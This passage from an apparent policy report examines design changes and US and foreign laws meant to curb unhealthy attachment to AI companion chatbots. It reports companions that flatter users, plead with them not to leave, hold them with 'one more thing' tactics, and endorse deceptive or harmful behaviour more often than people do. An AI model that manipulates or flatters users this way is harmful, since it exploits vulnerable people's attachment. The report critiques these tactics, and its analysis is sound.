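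*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists delays and other small obstacles from earlier research that companies could adapt. Before an app opens, the user might have to watch a breathing animation, follow a moving dot with a finger, rotate the phone three times or look at their own face through the front camera. Another proposal is a short delay before AI-generated content appears.

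The strong result for One Sec did not involve companions, and a pause before each chatbot reply could lengthen a conversation. Adding ten seconds to each of 60 replies would lengthen it by ten minutes, unless the user gave up waiting. Measuring only minutes would then make the delay look harmful even if people sent fewer messages.

Optional delays affect only users who turn them on, so they will probably reach people who already look for help. Default limits reach more people, though for minors their effect depends heavily on which parents lift them.

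### Less warmth and simpler goodbyes

Companies can also change how a companion behaves. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people given less relationship-seeking chatbots became less attached, and their well-being was not measurably worse. The trial is the strongest direct evidence for any design change. But its participants were a cross-section of UK adults using a new chatbot, and someone who has relied on a warm companion for a year may react quite differently when it becomes colder.

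Chen and Hiniker recommend a less drastic option, in which a companion matches the intimacy that the user expresses. This would stop a companion from declaring love to someone who wanted help with an essay, but a user who professed love would still get affection in return. *Frictionless Love* (2026), which analyzed 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions in different roles, suggests stricter requirements for riskier roles such as romantic partner. These requirements might be hard to apply to a general chatbot, because the same conversation can move from homework to flirting.

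In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update had cut ChatGPT replies that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance by about 80%. The estimate doesn't measure whether users became less dependent. OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid ChatGPT from engaging romantically, encouraging emotional dependence or claiming to be human. According to *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), these protections apply automatically when OpenAI's system estimates that someone is under 18, and users can't turn them off.

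Companies might not make such changes everywhere, because flattery attracts users. A legislative analysis of California's SB 1119 cites research by Stanford computer scientists in which chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did. Users trusted flattering chatbots more and wanted to use them more.

A smaller change is to have companions simply accept a goodbye. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, this saved people less than a minute and a half, but it respects a wish the user has just stated. Drexel researchers who studied teenagers on Reddit suggest going a little further, with what Neuroscience News calls "off-ramps," ways to leave a chatbot that don't feel abrupt or final.

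These changes require no effort from users, so they should reach people who would never open a settings menu. They could matter more for poorer teenagers in the United States, who are more likely than richer ones to use Character.AI, but only if the apps they choose make the changes. No trial has tested whether the benefits differ by income.

### Referral to other people

The most common kind of referral is crisis referral, in which the chatbot gives a user who expresses suicidal thoughts a hotline number or other help. Referral can also mean encouraging a lonely user to call a friend or join a group, but few laws require this.

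Direct evidence on whether everyday suggestions work is hard to find, but there is some reason to try them. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which in turn may have made them lonelier. The study didn't assign people to use chatbots, so it can't rule out other causes.

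AI companions that refer users to outside support could widen the gap between people with and without support, unless the help they suggest is free and easy to reach. A suggestion to see a friend helps only users who have one, and therapy and evening classes cost money. In the US, the 988 crisis line is free and easy to reach in an emergency, but users who are lonely and not in crisis have fewer options.

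Referral may also suit people who need help managing their use. In the study of people with cognitive impairment, one participant's doctor recommended a chat interface that discouraged continuous use. However, according to the study, controls operated by caregivers can leave users with less say over their own information.

### Age limits and sudden endings

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by late November, with a two-hour daily cap in the meantime. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) links the change to a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide. Teenagers could still use other parts of the service, such as interactive stories.

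An age limit requires no self-control from a teenager who can't get around it. But there is little public evidence on how many teenagers responded to age limits by giving up companions, lying about their age or moving to another app. Australia's social media ban has had weak early results, which is a reason to be cautious about how well age limits would work for companions.

A sudden design change can also cause distress. In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika shortly after Italy's data protection authority acted against the app over risks to minors. Many adult users had treated their companion as a romantic partner, and some said it now seemed like a different person. In March, Luka restored the old behavior for people who had joined before the change. In a 2024 working paper, De Freitas and other researchers found that users who felt their companion had lost its identity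 were more likely to mourn it.

The reaction had precedents. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an earlier study of Replika users by Laestadius and colleagues, in which people reported intense loss when a company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans* adds that Replika updates made in response to concerns about sexual and emotional violence also erased companions' personalities. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that research participants may also grieve if they lose a companion when a study ends.

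These accounts come mainly from people who were upset enough to describe their experience, so they don't show how common the distress was. They also don't show that Luka should have left the feature unchanged, but they are a reason for companies to warn users, let them save their conversations and make changes gradually. These precautions matter most for people with no other support, who are likely to lose the most when a companion disappears.

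### What the laws require

The main state laws differ in how much they do for adults.

| Law | Main rules | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Crisis referral; notice at the start and every three hours | Covered |
| California, SB 243 | Crisis referral; notice if a reasonable person could be misled; break reminders and limits on sexual material for known minors | Covered by the first two rules |
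| California, SB 1119 | Time limits, safety plans and alerts to parents | Not the focus |
| New York, S9051B | Ban on 12 "unsafe" features | Covered until they pass an age check |

AGORA's database of AI laws gives the text of the first New York law in *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). The law covers only systems that meet every part of a narrow definition, and it exempts products that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. That could leave out general chatbots, which most people in the 467-person survey named as their companion. Companies that break the law face penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The notice rule took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

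California's governor had signed SB 243 by October 13, 2025 (California Governor's Office, 2025). The law does not require repeated notices or break reminders for adults. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, companies must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 in September 2026. CalMatters, a California news outlet, reports that the law sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans and obliges chatbot operators to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from companions that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation.

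The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the bill as it stood on June 25, before further amendments. That version set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change. It also barred notifications at certain hours and banned chatbots from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needed to return often, soliciting gifts or flattering a child excessively. The default limits would apply to every child, but parents would get alerts only if they had connected their account to the child's.

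The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) goes much further into how a companion may behave. It covers generative AI systems that hold an ongoing conversation, apart from narrow business and technical tools that can't discuss other topics. Among other things, such a system may not do the following with a minor:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions
- imply a personal relationship with the user
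- present personal opinions or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- raise the user's emotions unprompted
- use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago
- encourage secrecy or isolation

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on October 28, 2026, and its text sets a start date of January 1, 2027. *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions a news report that gave June 1, but *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) also gives January 1. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

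The law targets relationship-seeking behavior, for which there is direct evidence, but only partly covers engagement optimization. It bans outputs that optimize engagement at the expense of the system's safety guardrails, so optimizing engagement without weakening the guardrails seems to remain legal. A plea not to leave would count as an emotional appeal, but the promise of "one more thing," which held people longest in the goodbye experiment, might not. California's June wording on discouraging breaks seems to fit that tactic better.

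New York's law also contains no transition period for existing relationships. On New Year's Eve, a teenager's companion may profess affection and remember last week's argument, then have to stop the next day. That would resemble the Replika change unless companies start earlier and explain what is happening.

A company can't offer the banned features to anyone whose age it hasn't checked, so adults get these protections only until they pass an age check. An adult who wanted a less clingy companion could decline the check as a kind of commitment device. But the company might refuse to serve them, and they could still take the check whenever they felt lonely.

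### Other states, the federal government and abroad

By September 2026, twelve states had passed AI companion laws, but only those in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to direct those who express suicidal thoughts to help. Ten added duties for minors, such as blocking sexual content, preventing manipulation and offering parental controls. New York was one of the two exceptions until it passed S9051B.

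Some laws give adults a little more protection. Washington's law bars chatbots from claiming to be human to any user. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require extra steps for people who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. For minors, Connecticut bans companions foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions, much as the bill Newsom vetoed would have.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) describes the CHATBOT Act, a federal bill that Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026. The bill would let parents set time limits and disable rewards and notifications, which would help most where parents have time to use these controls. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions and require a notice to all users every 30 minutes. Adults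 would therefore see many more of the notices that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed broader protection for adults in draft rules on humanlike AI services. Companies would have to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use, intervene when they detected dependence, and let people leave emotional companions easily. Minors would need a guardian's consent. The rule on leaving addresses goodbyes more directly than the American laws do.

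In November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, with access from 13 if parents agree. The resolution isn't binding, but the EU's AI Act already bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities linked to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if this distorts people's behavior and is likely to cause significant harm. The Act is unusual in mentioning economic situation. It would be difficult to prove that a companion exploited someone's poverty or isolation, particularly if the behavior emerged from training rather than a deliberate plan.

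### Objections to the laws and replies to them

Weak age checks could undermine any law that protects only minors. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, and its age estimates are right 90% of the time for both minors and adults. It would identify 90 minors and miss 10. It would also treat 90 adults as minors, so half the people under restrictions would be adults who then had to prove their age.

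New York won't let companies rely on a user's claim to be an adult, although companies may accept a claim to be a minor. Teenagers therefore can't get around the rule just by lying about their age, but they could still borrow a relative's identity, as some Chinese children did to keep gaming.

Ambrose, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, proposes an optional "child flag" instead. A parent would set it once on a device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to respect it. This would avoid checking everyone's age, but it would protect only children whose parents set the flag. Parents with little time or technical knowledge are probably less likely to do so, though using one setting per device is far easier than managing separate controls in every app.

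LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, notes that companies must offer at least one age check that works without government identification and must delete the data after the check. These rules should make it easier for adults without a passport or driver's license to use a full-featured chatbot. But they don't protect teenagers' privacy from their parents. A teenager who confides in a chatbot because of trouble at home might stop if a parent could receive an alert.

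The most serious objection to restrictions is that they could take support from people who have little else. Companions are available at any hour for little or no money, as *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out, and few therapists can match that. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes a study that identified "satisfied dependents," who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use. Taking away their companions might reduce problematic use but make them lonelier.

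The Business Council of New York State argues in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that S9051B would also hurt lower-income students most, because some use AI in place of a private tutor. The council represents companies that would have to comply, but the concern is reasonable. In May, the council claimed that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from important online tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

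The final law bans chatbot features rather than minors' access to chatbots, so that description goes too far. A chatbot may still explain algebra, or respond directly when a teenager asks for help with a bad mood. But the cost of complying might lead some companies to block minors altogether, and families who could pay for a tutor would then lose less than those who couldn't.

New York's memory rule is harder to defend. If a teenager mentions being bullied on Monday, the chatbot can't use that information on Tuesday, even to suggest telling a teacher. OpenAI argues that memory helps ChatGPT recognize worrying patterns. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to respond to repeated signs of crisis, which may be difficult without some record of earlier conversations. A narrower rule could ban companies from using such memories to prolong a conversation but let them use the memories for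 safety.

The year-long study that Hedrih describes suggests that some of the support companions give lonely people may not last. So does the follow-up of Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions*, where continued use predicted lower well-being, even when the researchers looked only at the 331 people still using chatbots. Neither study tested what happens when a law takes a companion away, so they don't settle the question.

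S9051B is also more open to a First Amendment challenge than a rule on autoplay would be, because it restricts the content of replies, including opinions and flattery. In the lawsuit over the 14-year-old's death, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold at that early stage that Character.AI's output was protected speech, which left the issue open. Users may also have a right to receive what a chatbot generates, even if the chatbot itself has no free speech rights. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. It is unclear, for example, whether praise for a good essay counts as flattery.

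Finally, critics argue that lawmakers are copying rules from social media without evidence that they suit chatbots. Ambrose opposes time limits, restrictions on targeted ads and universal age checks partly for this reason. OpenAI praised SB 1119 for recognizing that AI is not social media, although OpenAI's own break reminders and Quiet Hours closely resemble features of social media apps. In *Governing AI Companionship*, Wu (2026) argues that age restrictions could apply to companions but depend on the technology for enforcing them, and that the effect of laws against addictive design remains uncertain. Lawsuits and antitrust measures seem more promising to Wu.

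Leaving companions unchanged also exposes people to untested designs, so a lack of evidence doesn't always justify waiting. It is a better reason to start with changes that inconvenience users little, such as neutral goodbyes, and to measure the effects of the others. Most of the new state laws take effect at different times in 2027, so researchers could compare teenagers in states with and without each rule. The June version of California's SB 1119 also gave qualified researchers access to anonymized audit data. Researchers would need the data to include some measure of family income or support to tell whether the rules narrow social gaps.

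### The evidence for each measure

Every entry in the last column is an inference, because no study of these measures in AI companions has compared their effects by income or education.

| Measure | Effort from the user | Evidence that it reduces use or attachment | Expected effect on social gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | High | Older technologies only; small effect | Little change, or slightly wider |
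| Repeated "not human" notices | High | None | Could widen if they hurt isolated users |
| Default time limits | Low, unless a parent must act | Older technologies only | Could narrow if few families lift them |
| Optional delays | High at first | Older technologies only | Could widen if uptake is unequal |
| Less relationship-seeking behavior | None | Direct; less attachment over four weeks | Could narrow the gap between isolated people and others |
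| Neutral goodbyes | None | Direct; shorter stays after a farewell | Little change, or slightly narrower |
| Everyday referral to people | High | None | Could widen without free, nearby options |
| Age limits | Low if enforcement works | Older technologies only; weak early results | Depends on who evades them and who loses support |
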